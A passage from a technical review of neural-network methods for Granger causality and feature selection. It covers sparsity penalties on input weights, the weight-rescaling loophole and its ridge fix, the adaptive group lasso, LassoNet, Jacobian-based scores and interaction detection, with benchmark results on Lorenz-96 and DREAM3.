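The weights at lag 1 appear in one of these norms, those at lag 2 in two, and so on. With $K = 3$, a column whose only non-zero weight is a 1 at lag 1 adds $1$ to the penalty, while the same weight at lag 3 adds $1 + 1 + 1 = 3$. The proximal step works from the longest lag to the shortest. Suppose one hidden unit has weights 0.5 at lag 1 and 0.1 at lag 2, and the threshold is 0.2. The step first sets the lag 2 weight to zero, then shrinks the pair $(0.5, 0)$ to $(0.3, 0)$, so the series keeps only lag 1. In general, a series keeps all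 its lags up to some point and none beyond it, and if that point is zero, the link is absent. A researcher can therefore set $K$ generously and use the penalty to select the lags.

Another version uses an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, which needs no maximum lag because it reads the series one time point at a time and carries a memory forward. Four matrices determine how each new observation affects what the network forgets, stores and outputs, and what new content it computes. The input column of series $j$ is now its columns from all four matrices stacked together, and if every entry is zero, the series can't enter the network at any time. The group lasso and the proximal step work as before. For long recordings, the gradients are approximate because the method cuts the series into segments and treats each as independent.

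### What the penalty guarantees at a minimum

At a global minimum of the penalised objective, every input that does not affect the network's output has a zero column, so a non-zero column proves functional dependence. Suppose the output did not depend on $x_j$ but the column $W_{:j}$ was not zero. Setting the column to zero would leave the network's function unchanged, by the argument behind the proposition of Zheng and colleagues. The prediction error would stay the same and the penalty would fall by $\lambda\|W_{:j}\|$, so the original weights could not have been a global minimum. Dinh and Ho (2020) use the same step in their proofs in *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks*.

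We can also freeze $x_j$ at any constant $c$ by adding $cW_{:j}$ to the biases when we delete the column. The biases carry no penalty, so the penalty again falls by $\lambda\|W_{:j}\|$, and at a global minimum the training error must rise by at least that much. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a norm of 1.41, freezing the input at any value must add at least 0.141 to the error.

We can rarely be sure that training reaches a global minimum, because the objective is not convex and gradient methods can stop at whichever local minimum they reach. Part of the guarantee still holds at a local minimum, where any input the network ignores has a column of zeros. Shrinking the column for $x_j$ by 10% has the same effect as feeding the network 90% of $x_j$. If the network ignores $x_j$, this leaves the error unchanged and lowers the penalty, so a network whose column for $x_j$ is non-zero isn't at a local minimum.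 A run stopped early can still produce such a network. The bound on the training error no longer holds. At a local minimum, shrinking a non-zero column raises the error at first, but the error may fall again as the column shrinks further, so the network may be using an input that a better network would leave out.

Training can also give a relevant input exactly zero weight. Suppose the target is $x_j^2$, where $x_j$ is symmetric around zero and independent of the other inputs. If the column of $x_j$ is zero, the average gradient with respect to that column is also zero, because the contributions from positive and negative values of $x_j$ cancel. Any positive $\lambda$ then keeps the column at zero, even though a network that used $x_j$ could predict the target well.

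Tank and colleagues recovered links accurately without random restarts and found that wide networks helped. In the more chaotic Lorenz-96 setting, going from 5 to 100 hidden units raised the AUROC from 0.910 to 0.945 for the feed-forward networks and from 0.869 to 0.952 for the recurrent ones, in a single run of each. They suggest that spare units make the non-convex objective easier to minimise.

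### The loophole in the later layers

The guarantee assumes that a minimum exists. For a ReLU network with a penalty on the first layer only, it usually doesn't.

A unit with input weight $w$ and outgoing weight $v$, both positive, gives a path of total strength $a = wv$. The penalty is $\lambda$ when $w = v = 1$ and $0.01\lambda$ when $w = 0.01$ and $v = 100$, although both choices give the same output on every input. This is the same rescaling that makes column norms a poor measure of strength. As long as any column is non-zero, halving the first layer (biases included) and doubling the outgoing weights lowers the objective. This step can be repeated indefinitely, so the penalty can be brought arbitrarily close to zero without changing the network's output.

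Over many rounds, training by itself shrinks the early weights $w$ and increases the later weights $v$. The proximal step shortens $w$, which makes the prediction too small. The next gradient step corrects this by raising both $w$ and $v$, and the proximal step then shortens only $w$. As $v$ grows, so does the gradient with respect to $w$, because it contains $v$ as a factor. Inputs then pass the test $\|G_j\| > \lambda$ more easily, so the same nominal $\lambda$ removes fewer and fewer of them.

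Tank and colleagues' objective has this gap because it doesn't penalize later weights. With the sigmoid and tanh, which they name as typical activations, larger later weights can offset smaller input weights only approximately. But tiny input weights can still produce a full-sized effect, so the gap remains. It probably has little effect on their simulations, which rank links by raising $\lambda$ step by step, because a ranking doesn't depend on what any particular $\lambda$ means.

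### A ridge penalty on the later weights

The obvious repair is to charge for the later weights too. Add a ridge penalty $\mu v^2$ to the unit above. For a given total strength $a$, training can divide the work between $w$ and $v$ in whichever way costs least. Substituting $|w| = |a|/|v|$, with $v$ positive, the cost is

$$\lambda\frac{|a|}{v} + \mu v^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $v$ to zero gives $v^3 = \lambda|a|/(2\mu)$. At that point the first term equals $2\mu v^2$, so the total is $3\mu v^2$, or

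$$3\mu^{1/3}\left(\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^{2/3}|a|^{2/3}.$$

The two penalties together act like a single penalty proportional to $|a|^{2/3}$, which is $3|a|^{2/3}$ when $\lambda = 2$ and $\mu = 1$. The penalty is then 3 for a path of strength 1 (with $w = v = 1$) and only 12 for a path of strength 8 (with $w = 4$ and $v = 2$). For a weak path of strength $\tfrac18$ it is 0.75, or 6 per unit of strength, which is four times the rate for the path of strength 8.

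This penalty shrinks weak links more and strong links less than a lasso on $a$ itself, which seems desirable in a method for selecting inputs. But its slope is infinite at zero, which creates another problem, because a useful input whose coefficient reaches zero may stay there. In the blood-pressure example, predicting $B_t$ by $aH_{t-1}$ gave an expected error of $2 - 2a + 2a^2$. With a penalty of $0.3|a|^{2/3}$ added, the best coefficient is about 0.43, close to the unpenalised 0.5. Yet a coefficient that starts below about 0.001 shrinks to zero, because increasing it from there adds more to the penalty than it removes from the error.

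The ridge penalty $\mu$ can be small because the effective penalty scales as $\mu^{1/3}$, so reducing $\mu$ a thousandfold reduces the effective penalty only tenfold. But $\mu$ must be positive, because at $\mu = 0$ the effective penalty vanishes and the loophole returns.

In *Sparse-Input Neural Networks for High-dimensional Nonparametric Regression and Classification*, Feng and Simon (2017) use this combination, with a ridge penalty on all later layers. On the first layer they mix the group lasso with an ordinary lasso, so that each hidden unit also connects to only a few of the remaining inputs. They intended the method for biological data with thousands of measurements on a few hundred people. They usually fixed the ridge strength at 0.001 or less and found that it hardly affected prediction.

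Feng and Simon's theory replaces the ridge penalty with a hard limit on the size of the other parameters, which also closes the loophole. With $n$ observations and $p$ inputs, they show that the total weight on irrelevant inputs shrinks roughly like $\sqrt{(\log p)/n}$. Going from 100 inputs to 10,000 only doubles $\log p$, so extra irrelevant inputs do little harm. In a simulation with a known network of four hidden units, the irrelevant weights shrank slightly faster than predicted, with an exponent of 0.58 instead of 0.5. The result applies only to a global minimum, and they acknowledge the "disconnect" between that assumption and their algorithm. Weights that tend to zero as the number of observations grows need not be exactly zero for any particular data set.

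### Pricing each input separately: the adaptive group lasso

A procedure is selection-consistent if, with enough data, it almost certainly gives non-zero weight columns to exactly the relevant inputs. The group lasso has trouble with this because it applies the same penalty strength to every input. A penalty strong enough to remove all the irrelevant inputs may also heavily shrink the weights of the relevant ones.

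Dinh and Ho (2020), in *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso*, train twice. The first pass uses the group lasso, or no penalty at all, and gives each input a provisional column norm $\|\hat W_{:j}\|$. The second pass starts the fit afresh with the penalty

$$\zeta \sum_j \frac{\|W_{:j}\|}{\|\hat W_{:j}\|^{\gamma}},$$

where $\zeta$ takes the place of $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ is now a fixed exponent, 2 in their experiments. If two inputs have provisional norms of 0.9 and 0.1, the second pass multiplies their prices by 1.23 and 100. As the data grow, the provisional norms of irrelevant inputs tend to zero and their prices to infinity, while the prices of relevant inputs stay bounded.

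They first proved consistency for networks with one hidden layer of tanh units, and later for deep networks whose activation functions are analytic, meaning locally equal to a power series. These include tanh and the sigmoid but not ReLU, which has a kink at zero. The proof for deep networks assumes that the data come from a network of the given architecture plus random noise, that no input is an exact function of the others, that all weights lie within fixed limits, and that training finds the global minimum. Its assumptions about correlation between inputs are weaker than those in the usual theory of the lasso.

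The second pass made a large difference in simulations. Dinh and Ho generated 100 data sets of 5,000 observations from random networks with three hidden layers, where 10 of 50 inputs were relevant. They trained with proximal steps, so no cut-off was necessary. The adaptive version found exactly the right ten inputs in 63 of the 100 runs, while the plain group lasso never did. With $\lambda$ chosen for the best predictions, the plain version kept every relevant input and some irrelevant ones in every run but one, which failed. The adaptive version sometimes removed relevant inputs. This is consistent with its method, which penalizes a relevant input very heavily if its provisional column is small.

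Zero exact recoveries out of 100 is compatible with the AUROC of 0.99 that Tank and colleagues report for a similar penalty, because the AUROC measures only the ranking. It doesn't require any single $\lambda$ to separate true links from absent ones perfectly, and one false link in 400 prevents an exact recovery.

Selections are less consistent on real data. Dinh and Ho applied the adaptive version to a Turkish survey in which 170 people, about half of them divorced, rated 54 statements about their marriage. In 100 runs on the same data, five statements were each selected more than 75 times, and every other statement fewer than 50 times. A network using only those five predicted divorce with 98.1% accuracy, compared with 97.7% for one using all 54. The five are clearly enough for prediction, but a single run could have selected a somewhat different set.

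### LassoNet

Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, tie each input's column to a single number. Their network has a direct linear connection from each input to the output, with weight $\theta_j$, next to the usual hidden layers. The penalty is $\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|$, and training must respect the constraint

$$|w_{kj}| \le M|\theta_j| \quad \text{for every hidden unit } k.$$

If $\theta_j$ is zero, the whole column of weights for input $j$ is zero and the network ignores that input. Setting $M = 0$ leaves only the linear part, which is the ordinary lasso, while a very large $M$ means the constraint barely restricts the weights. The default is $M = 10$.

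The proximal step adjusts an input's linear and hidden-layer weights together. To some extent, this prevents the network from dropping an input with a purely non-linear effect, whose linear weight should be near zero. Suppose there is one hidden unit, with $M = 1$, a threshold of 0.1, a linear weight of 0.1 and a hidden-layer weight of 0.5. Thresholding the linear weight alone would reduce it to zero. The joint step instead sets both weights to 0.25, because the hidden-layer weight is large enough to keep the linear weight above zero.

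LassoNet starts from a fully trained network with all inputs and raises $\lambda$ a little at a time, continuing from the previous weights, until no inputs are left. Producing this sequence of networks takes little more computation than training one network. Starting from few inputs and adding more, as is common for the linear lasso, led to local minima with worse predictions on new data. One possible reason, as in the example of $x_j^2$, is that an input that starts at zero may never get a gradient large enough to enter.

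Large weights in later layers can still offset small input weights under this constraint. With $M = 10$, a linear weight of 0.001 permits input weights of up to 0.01, and an outgoing weight of 100 brings the path back to full strength for a penalty of only $0.001\lambda$. Starting from a trained network and taking a limited number of steps probably keeps this offsetting small, but nothing in the objective prevents it.

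Lemhadri and colleagues tested the method on Boston house prices, using 13 real predictors and 13 columns of pure noise. The network with the lowest test error used 13 inputs, 12 of them real, though Dinh and Ho report 11 real and 2 noise for the same experiment. Most of their other tests measure prediction. On recordings of spoken letters, 50 of the 617 inputs gave 88.5% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for all 617 and 79.3% to 87.7% for sets of 50 chosen by three other methods. This is useful for someone who wants to measure fewer things, but it can't show whether the method chose the right inputs, because nobody knows which those are. Lemhadri and colleagues recommend checking the selected inputs with hypothesis tests or knowledge of the subject.

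### How well the networks recover known links

The main simulation of Tank and colleagues uses the Lorenz-96 equations with 20 variables arranged in a circle:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = (x_{i+1} - x_{i-2})\,x_{i-1} - x_i + F.$$

The forcing $F$ controls how chaotic the system is. Each variable depends on itself and three neighbours, so 80 of the 400 possible links exist. The first version of the paper used 10 hidden units per network, and the later version used 100. Both versions report the average AUROC over five runs.

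| Forcing | Time points | Feed-forward, first version | Recurrent, first version | Feed-forward, later version | Recurrent, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 250 | – | – | 0.866 | 0.813 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.957 | 0.761 | 0.966 | 0.934 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.991 | 0.900 | 0.984 | 0.960 |
| 40 | 250 | – | – | 0.840 | 0.751 |
| 40 | 500 | 0.865 | 0.875 | 0.896 | 0.878 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 0.920 | 0.963 | 0.955 | 0.944 |

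In both versions, the networks rank links very well with 1,000 time points, and more data helps. The recurrent networks did better in the chaotic setting in the first version, but the feed-forward networks lead in every setting in the later one, so the later results don't support choosing recurrent networks for chaotic data.

The later version adds two comparisons. The first infers links from a recurrent network's attention weights, which determine how much each input counts at each moment, and scored between 0.536 and 0.855. The second, which is close to Granger's original idea, retrains a recurrent network without each series in turn and measures how much the error rises. It scored about 0.5, no better than guessing. Tank and colleagues suggest this is likely because unpenalised networks overfit short recordings and because the remaining series often carry the same signal as the missing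 one.

The networks still did well on linear systems, which don't require their flexibility. When each series depended on the last two values of its causes, the feed-forward networks reached 0.951 with 1,000 time points, and the recurrent networks reached 0.978.

To compare penalties, Tank and colleagues set $F = 20$, simulated 750 time points and varied the maximum lag $K$. As $K$ rose from 5 to 20, the AUROC of the group lasso fell from 0.892 to 0.842, while that of the hierarchical penalty went from 0.945 to 0.943. The gap is wider in the later version, where the group lasso fell from 0.881 to 0.805 and the hierarchical penalty went from 0.955 to 0.952. Quadrupling the maximum lag gives every column four times as many weights that can fit noise, and the hierarchical penalty penalizes most of the new ones heavily. The test favors this penalty, though, because all the true links in Lorenz-96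 act at lag 1, according to *GRACE* (2026), which uses the same equations. A system in which one series affects another only after a long delay would be harder, because the hierarchical penalty penalizes weights at long lags the most.

DREAM3, a public challenge in reconstructing gene networks, is closer to a real application. It has five simulated gene networks of 100 genes each, two modelled on the bacterium *E. coli* and three on yeast. Each has 46 recordings of 21 time points, with some factors left unmeasured. The recurrent neural networks had the highest AUROC on all five, ahead of a linear model with a lasso and two other published methods. The feed-forward neural networks beat these earlier methods on two of the yeast datasets, tied on the third, and scored slightly below the best of them on the two *E. coli* datasets.

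### What newer methods report

Poonia, Divo and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Neural Granger Causality with xLSTMs*, keep the separate networks and the penalised columns but use xLSTM, a newer and more powerful recurrent design. Their method, GC-xLSTM, also learns a penalty strength for each column during training. The update lowers this strength fastest for the columns with the largest norms, so strong inputs become lightly penalised while weak ones stay heavily penalised. This closely resembles the adaptive group lasso, done in a single pass. The paper reports good results on three data sets.

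The GC-xLSTM paper presents exact zeros as an advantage over Tank and colleagues' method, arguing that the older penalty leaves small weights that later layers can amplify. That is true of networks trained by plain gradient descent or Adam, but Tank and colleagues used proximal steps and got exact zeros from the start. Even with exact zeros, a nonzero column can still shrink while later weights grow, since the GC-xLSTM objective doesn't penalize later weights either.

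Muhammad and colleagues apply the penalty to gates instead of input weights. Their network, Mask2Cause, predicts all series at once and contains a table of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each possible link. Each number is a gate that controls how much the prediction of one series can use another. The method reports these gates as its scores, so there is no need to choose a rule for turning a column of weights into a link. Two earlier weaknesses remain in a new form. First, the gate enters the network as a logarithm added to an attention score, so a gate of 0.01 subtracts about 4.6, and other weights, which carry no penalty, can add some of that back. Second, a closed gate is weaker evidence that a series is unused than a zero column is. In a network with several layers, series 3 can still affect the prediction of series 2 through series 1 when the direct gate is closed, although Muhammad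 and colleagues find that the gates still work well in practice.

A network may learn the right structure without a sparsity penalty. *Emergent Granger Causality in Neural Networks* (2025) reports recovering links in a 20-variable Lorenz system with only dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training, and weight decay, a form of ridge penalty. It infers the links from changes in the prediction errors, because the columns of input weights don't become zero without a sparsity penalty. The results are averages over only two runs.

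Lorenz-96, one of the old benchmarks, now comes in larger sizes. With 100 variables and 1,000 time points, *GRACE* found about 78% of the true links and reported no false ones, although it assumes that the effects of different causes add up and in Lorenz-96 they multiply. DREAM3, another old benchmark, remains difficult. *fastC-GC and fastC-GC* (2026) compares recent methods by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and, for a random one, close to the share of possible links that are true. A method based on statistical independence tests had the best average over the five networks, 0.113, while CUTS+, a neural network method, averaged 0.047. With only five networks, none of the differences tested was statistically significant.

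## Non-linear dependence and what weights miss

Training gives an input weight only if using the input lowers the training error. That depends on which functions the model can compute and how the loss measures error, so a target can depend on an input that gets zero weight. The table shows this for three targets. The inputs are independent, symmetric around zero and lie between $-1$ and $1$. The noise $\varepsilon$ is independent and Gaussian with variance 1, and there is unlimited data.

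| Target | Linear model | Sum of one-input curves | Network, squared error | Network, Gaussian likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y = x^2$ | misses $x$ | detects $x$ | detects $x$ | detects $x$ |
| $y = x_1x_2$ | misses both | misses both | detects both | detects both |
| $y = (2 + x)\varepsilon$ | misses $x$ | misses $x$ | misses $x$ | detects $x$ |

### Curves and products

For $y = x^2$, the best slope in a linear model is

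$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x, y)}{\operatorname{Var}(x)} = \frac{E[x^3]}{\operatorname{Var}(x)} = 0,$$

because positive and negative values of $x$ cancel. The failure depends on the range of the data. If $x$ were spread evenly between 0 and 1, its correlation with $x^2$ would be 0.97 and a linear model would find it easily. A network can bend. Two ReLU units already give $\operatorname{relu}(x) + \operatorname{relu}(-x) = |x|$, and more units approximate the square, so $x$ gets non-zero weights unless training is stuck at a zero column.

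Sultan and Ombao tested a dependence of this kind. In their simulations, one series raises another by $\tanh|x|$, which is the same for $x$ and $-x$. They compared errors with and without each series. With three series and 1,000 time points, this comparison had an AUROC of 1.00 when one series drove the other two or two drove the third, and 0.88 when the series formed a chain. Each figure is an average over three data sets.

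Products are harder. If $y = x_1x_2$, the average of $y$ for a given $x_1$ is $x_1E[x_2] = 0$, so the best prediction from $x_1$ alone is zero, however flexible the model. Adding a curve in $x_2$ doesn't help, because that curve is flat too. The model has to combine the inputs before bending them, as in

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1 - x_2)^2,$$

and a hidden unit that receives both inputs can do this. Someone who screens inputs one at a time before training the network would discard both of them.

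If the inputs have nonzero averages $m_1$ and $m_2$, a linear model of their product gives $x_1$ the weight $m_2$ and $x_2$ the weight $m_1$, so the weights partly reveal the dependence. This may be why linear models do fairly well on the Lorenz-96 climate equations, which contain many products. *Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-explaining Neural Networks* (Marcinkevičs and Vogt, 2021) reports an AUROC of 0.940 for a linear model in the less chaotic setting, against 0.963 for the component-wise networks of Tank and colleagues. In the more chaotic setting, the linear model fell to 0.745, while the networks reached 0.979.

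### Inputs that change only the spread

In $y = (2 + x)\varepsilon$, let $x$ be $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability. The standard deviation of $y$ is then 1 or 3, so $y$ depends on $x$. But the average of $y$ is zero in both cases, and predicting the average minimises squared error. The lowest expected squared error is 5 whether or not the network uses $x$, so any penalty on the weights removes the column of $x$.

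A loss that also scores the predicted spread detects the dependence. The network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each observation, and training minimises the Gaussian negative log-likelihood,

$$\tfrac12\log\sigma^2 + \frac{(y - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The second term averages $\tfrac12$ when the variance is right. Without $x$, the best constant variance is 5 and the first term is $\tfrac12\log 5 \approx 0.80$. With $x$, the first term is 0 half the time and $\tfrac12\log 9 \approx 1.10$ the other half, which averages 0.55. Using $x$ lowers the loss by about 0.25, so its column stays nonzero under any penalty that adds less than that to the loss.

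Muhammad and colleagues built a benchmark to test this, with some links that affect only the mean and others that affect only the variance. On the variance-only links, their Mask2Cause network had an AUROC of 0.521, hardly better than guessing, when they trained it on squared error, and 1.000 when they used the Gaussian likelihood. Such links also occur outside simulations. In finance, volatility in one asset can predict volatility in another without predicting whether the second asset's price will rise. In retinoic acid signalling, changes in one binding protein alter how much the acid's level fluctuates but not its average.

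If the mean and the variance come from the same hidden layer, a zero column still proves that neither output depends on the input, but a non-zero column no longer shows which of the two the input affects. TS-LSNM, an earlier method that Muhammad and colleagues describe, uses separate networks for the mean and the spread and combines the scores from their weights.

Under a Gaussian likelihood, an input that changes only the asymmetry of $y$, or how often extreme values occur, doesn't lower the loss because it doesn't change the mean or the variance. Detecting such an input requires a likelihood with a more flexible shape, or a loss for particular quantiles, such as the level that $y$ exceeds 5% of the time. *Distributional Granger Causality* (2026) lists tests for Granger causality in variance, in tail events, in quantiles and in the whole distribution.

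The choice of loss is easy to overlook because it does not appear in the definitions. Horváth, Sultan and Ombao (2022), in *Granger Causality Using Neural Networks*, first define Granger causality by whether one series changes the probability of any event in another. For neural networks, they switch to whether the prediction function changes with the first series. The two definitions agree if the noise is additive and independent of the past, a condition that fails in this example.

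### How many hidden units

A network can only detect a non-linear dependence if it has enough hidden units to represent it. Zheng and colleagues simulated 20 variables with about 40 links, where each variable was a sum of smooth random functions of its causes, plus noise. They varied the number of hidden units from zero, which leaves a linear model, to 100, and measured the structural Hamming distance between the estimated graph and the true one.

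The distance dropped sharply between zero hidden units and very few, and kept falling up to 20. From 20 to 100 units, it stayed about the same with 1,000 samples but got worse with 200. A network with 19 inputs and 100 hidden units has 2,000 weights, ten for every sample in the smaller data set, so it can fit noise through irrelevant inputs. Tank and colleagues found that going up to 100 units helped on Lorenz-96, so 20 isn't the best number for every problem.

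The simulated effects are additive, so this experiment doesn't test products of inputs. In another comparison in the paper, which is relevant to products, Zheng and colleagues fitted a sum of one-input curves without a network. This model recovered the graph well when the true effects were additive and less well when they weren't, as we would expect from the table above.

They also tested both methods on 7,466 real measurements of 11 proteins and lipids in human immune cells, for which biologists have agreed on a network of links. The neural network found 13 links, of which 7 were right and 3 were reversed, and its distance from the agreed network was 16. The linear method found 16 links, with a distance of 22. The neural network's figures imply that the agreed network has 20 links, so a graph with no links would have a distance of 20, which is better than the linear method and not much worse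 than the neural network.

### Slopes instead of weights

The derivative $\partial f/\partial x_j$ of the network's output $f$ takes all the layers into account, so it is a better measure of strength than the column norm. Rescaling a hidden unit doesn't change it, and it is zero for an input whose paths cancel. It still depends on the units of measurement, so comparing inputs requires multiplying each derivative by the input's standard deviation.

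A derivative measures an input's effect at a single point. For $f = x^2$ it is $2x$, which is $-2$ at $x = -1$, 0 at $x = 0$ and 2 at $x = 1$. For $f = x_1x_2$ the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, so the effect of $x_1$ depends entirely on $x_2$. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (2014) calls this dependence on the point a deficiency and removes it by averaging over the inputs.

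There are several ways to average, and they can disagree completely. *Computing derivative-based global sensitivity measures using polynomial chaos expansions* (2014) defines three, a signed mean, a mean of absolute values and a mean of squares. With inputs spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$, and taking the root of the mean square, they give:

| Function | Signed mean | Mean absolute value | Root mean square |
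|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2$ | 0 | 1 | 1.15 |
| $x_1x_2$, slope in $x_1$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.58 |

The signed mean misses the same dependences that a linear model misses, even when the network has learned them perfectly. Zheng and colleagues define dependence using the root mean square, which squares the values so that positive and negative ones can't cancel.

The mean square also bounds an input's influence. If the inputs are independent and $x_j$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $s$, the part of the output's variance that involves $x_j$, alone or together with other inputs, is at most

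$$s^2\,E\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\right)^{\!2}\right].$$

*Derivative based global sensitivity analysis and its entropic link* (2023) compares these derivative measures with that part of the variance, called the total effect, as ways to screen inputs. A small mean square slope proves that the input matters little, but an input can also matter little when its mean square slope is large. For example, $0.01\sin(1000x)$ varies by at most 0.02, but its root mean square slope is about 7.

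In practice researchers average the slope over the recorded data, so they can also miss changes in the output that occur between recorded values. Suppose $x$ is a yes-or-no variable coded as 0 or 1, and the network computes a steep sigmoid, $1/(1 + e^{-20(x - 0.5)})$. The output rises from almost 0 to almost 1 between the two values, but its slope at both of them is only 0.0009. For such inputs it is better to change $x$ from 0 to 1 and measure how much the output changes.

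### Jacobian methods for Granger causality

The Jacobian is the table of all these derivatives at a given data point, one for each pair of output and input. Suryadi, Ong and Chew (2022), in *Jacobian Granger Causal Neural Networks for Analysis of Stationary and Nonstationary Data*, use it to score links, calling it "a more holistic measure compared to weights". They still train a separate network for each target. Each series at each lag enters through a single weight that acts as a gate, and a lasso penalty pushes the gates of useless inputs towards zero. After training, they ignore the gates and average the derivatives over time.

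The paper writes this average in two ways. The formula for the score takes the absolute value of the signed mean, while the procedure for removing small scores takes the mean of the absolute values. Only the mean of the absolute values is nonzero for a link such as $x^2$, so it is the better choice for anyone reusing the method.

Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Jacobian Regularizer-based Neural Granger Causality*, go further and put the Jacobian into the training objective. They have three objections to sparse first-layer weights. The weights are readable only if every target has its own network, the penalty may stop the network from learning complex relations, and a recurrent network uses the same input weights at every time step, so its columns can't show at which lag a series acts. Their alternative is one network for all the series, trained to minimise

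$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda\,\|J\|,$$

where $\|J\|$ is either the sum of the absolute derivatives or the sum of their squares. The squared version is much cheaper, because the derivatives of a few random combinations of the outputs are enough to estimate it.

The objections to separate networks and to recurrent weights are sound. The objection about complex relations is weaker, because Zheng and colleagues proved that zero columns don't restrict what a single-target network can compute. Any harm must come from the penalty shrinking useful weights or from training getting stuck. There is a better argument for the Jacobian penalty, which Zhou and colleagues don't make. Under the usual objective, a network can reduce the penalty by shrinking its input weights and enlarging later ones, but this leaves the Jacobian unchanged and so doesn't reduce a penalty on it. Horváth and colleagues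 noticed that the usual objective is degenerate, and they normalise the weights during training instead.

The two papers compare their methods with the component-wise feed-forward networks of Tank and colleagues, which they score by column norms. These are the AUROCs:

| Data | Reported by | Column norms | Jacobian after training | Squared Jacobian penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz-96, less chaotic | Suryadi and colleagues | 0.965 | 1.000 | – |
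| Lorenz-96, less chaotic | Zhou and colleagues | 0.997 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Lorenz-96, more chaotic | Suryadi and colleagues | 0.996 | 0.970 | – |
| Lorenz-96, more chaotic | Zhou and colleagues | 0.984 | 0.956 | 0.992 |
| Simulated brain scans | Suryadi and colleagues | 0.605 | 0.886 | – |
| Simulated brain scans | Zhou and colleagues | 0.875 | 0.912 | 0.898 |
| Predators and prey | Suryadi and colleagues | 0.897 | 0.999 | – |

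In both papers, column norms beat the Jacobian after training in the more chaotic Lorenz system, so reading slopes isn't always better than reading weights. The first paper's large gain on brain scans probably has another cause. Suryadi and colleagues attribute it to also giving their network the other series' values at the same moment as the target, and the one competing method that did the same scored 0.865. Column norms' scores on brain scans also differ far more between the papers (0.605 and 0.875) than the methods' scores do within the second paper, which used one simulated subject where the first used five.

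When Zhou and colleagues removed the penalty, the area under the precision–recall curve on the simulated brain scans fell from 0.749 to 0.266. Both numbers come from a network with no residual layers, the blocks that contain the activation functions. By the paper's formula, that network is linear, so the squared Jacobian penalty is an ordinary ridge penalty on its coefficients. With five residual layers, the area was 0.329. On Lorenz-96, however, the deep network did best. The penalty also helped recover dependencies from a standard recurrent network, raising its AUROC on the more chaotic Lorenz system from 0.661 to 0.942, and improved prediction on new data.

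The Jacobian penalty had the highest AUROC of ten methods on four of the five gene networks in the DREAM3 challenge, but its scores ranged from 0.560 to 0.678. Zhou and colleagues attribute these low scores to the small number of observations, which they say leads every neural method to overfit.

Slopes also show how a link changes over time. Suryadi and colleagues gave the network the date as an extra input and applied it to 751 weeks of share prices from 44 banks and other financial firms. For some firms, the influence of other firms shifted markedly around the 2007–2008 crisis. Without the date as an input, the network showed no such change.

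All of these methods still need a cut-off, because estimated slopes are almost never exactly zero. Suryadi and colleagues train three networks, drop every input that scores below 1% of the largest score, and keep the top-ranked inputs common to all three. This removes inputs that rank highly in one network only because of its starting weights, but not inputs that look useful because of a chance correlation in the data, since all three networks train on the same data. *Geometry-aware neural causal discovery for large-scale spatiotemporal systems* (2026) still averages the size of the derivatives over time and then ranks them or applies a threshold. A network trained on squared error predicts only the target's mean, so its Jacobian can't reveal an input that changes only the target's spread.

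### Reading interactions from the weights

Two inputs interact if the function can't be written as a sum of one part without $x_1$ and one part without $x_2$. For example, $x_1x_2$ has an interaction, but $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ doesn't. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) uses the fact that a network's output is just a weighted sum of its last hidden units, so two inputs can't interact unless some hidden unit receives both, directly or through earlier units.

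In an ordinary network nearly every unit receives every input, so a score is necessary. For a first-layer unit $k$ with input weights $w_{k1}$ and $w_{k2}$, Tsang and colleagues use

$$z_k\,\min(|w_{k1}|, |w_{k2}|),$$

where $z_k$ adds up the products of absolute weights along all paths from the unit to the output. The score of the pair is the sum over all first-layer units. They take the minimum because a unit with one large and one tiny weight is almost a function of one input. They also approximated a single ReLU unit by a quadratic formula and found that the coefficient of $x_1x_2$ is nearly proportional to the smaller weight. Like other path products, the score doesn't change when someone rescales a hidden unit.

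The score can report interactions that aren't there. Compare

$$\operatorname{relu}(x_1 + x_2) - \operatorname{relu}(-x_1 - x_2) = x_1 + x_2$$

with

$$\operatorname{relu}(x_1 + x_2) + \operatorname{relu}(-x_1 - x_2) = |x_1 + x_2|.$$

Both pairs of inputs score 2, but only the second pair interacts. Tsang and colleagues give a counterexample of the first kind and consider exact cancellation very unlikely in practice. A direct check on the trained network is to change both inputs together and separately, and compute

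$$f(1, 1) - f(1, 0) - f(0, 1) + f(0, 0).$$

If this isn't zero, the inputs interact. It is zero everywhere for the first function. It is also zero at these four points for the second, but changing the second input's value from 1 to $-1$ gives $-2$, so the check needs several sets of points.

On ten test functions with ten inputs each, the score ranked truly interacting pairs above other pairs with an average AUROC of 0.92. The best competing method, built from regression trees, reached 0.87, and three other methods reached 0.70 to 0.76. With 1,000 inputs, 10,000 samples and 950 true pairs, the score's AUROC was 0.984. On California house prices, the strongest pair was longitude and latitude, which makes sense because neither locates a house alone.

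A network can also use shared hidden units for effects that are separate. Tsang and colleagues therefore tried adding a small network for each input, to absorb the effect that input has on its own. This raised the AUROC on one test function from 0.85 to 0.996 but lowered it on another from 0.98 to 0.70. The second function contained $\sqrt{x_8^2 + x_9^2 + x_{10}^2}$, which a sum of three parabolas, one per input, approximates closely enough to hide the interaction. The method also tends to report $x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3$ as a single three-way interaction, and correlated inputs can make it report false interactions or miss real ones. To choose a cut-off in the ranking, Tsang and colleagues add the top-ranked interactions to a simpler additive model until it predicts held-out data as well as the full network.

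### Coefficients that vary with the data

Column norms have no sign, so they can't tell whether one series pushes another up or down. Marcinkevičs and Vogt keep the form of a linear model but let a network compute its coefficients. Their model, called GVAR, predicts series $i$ by

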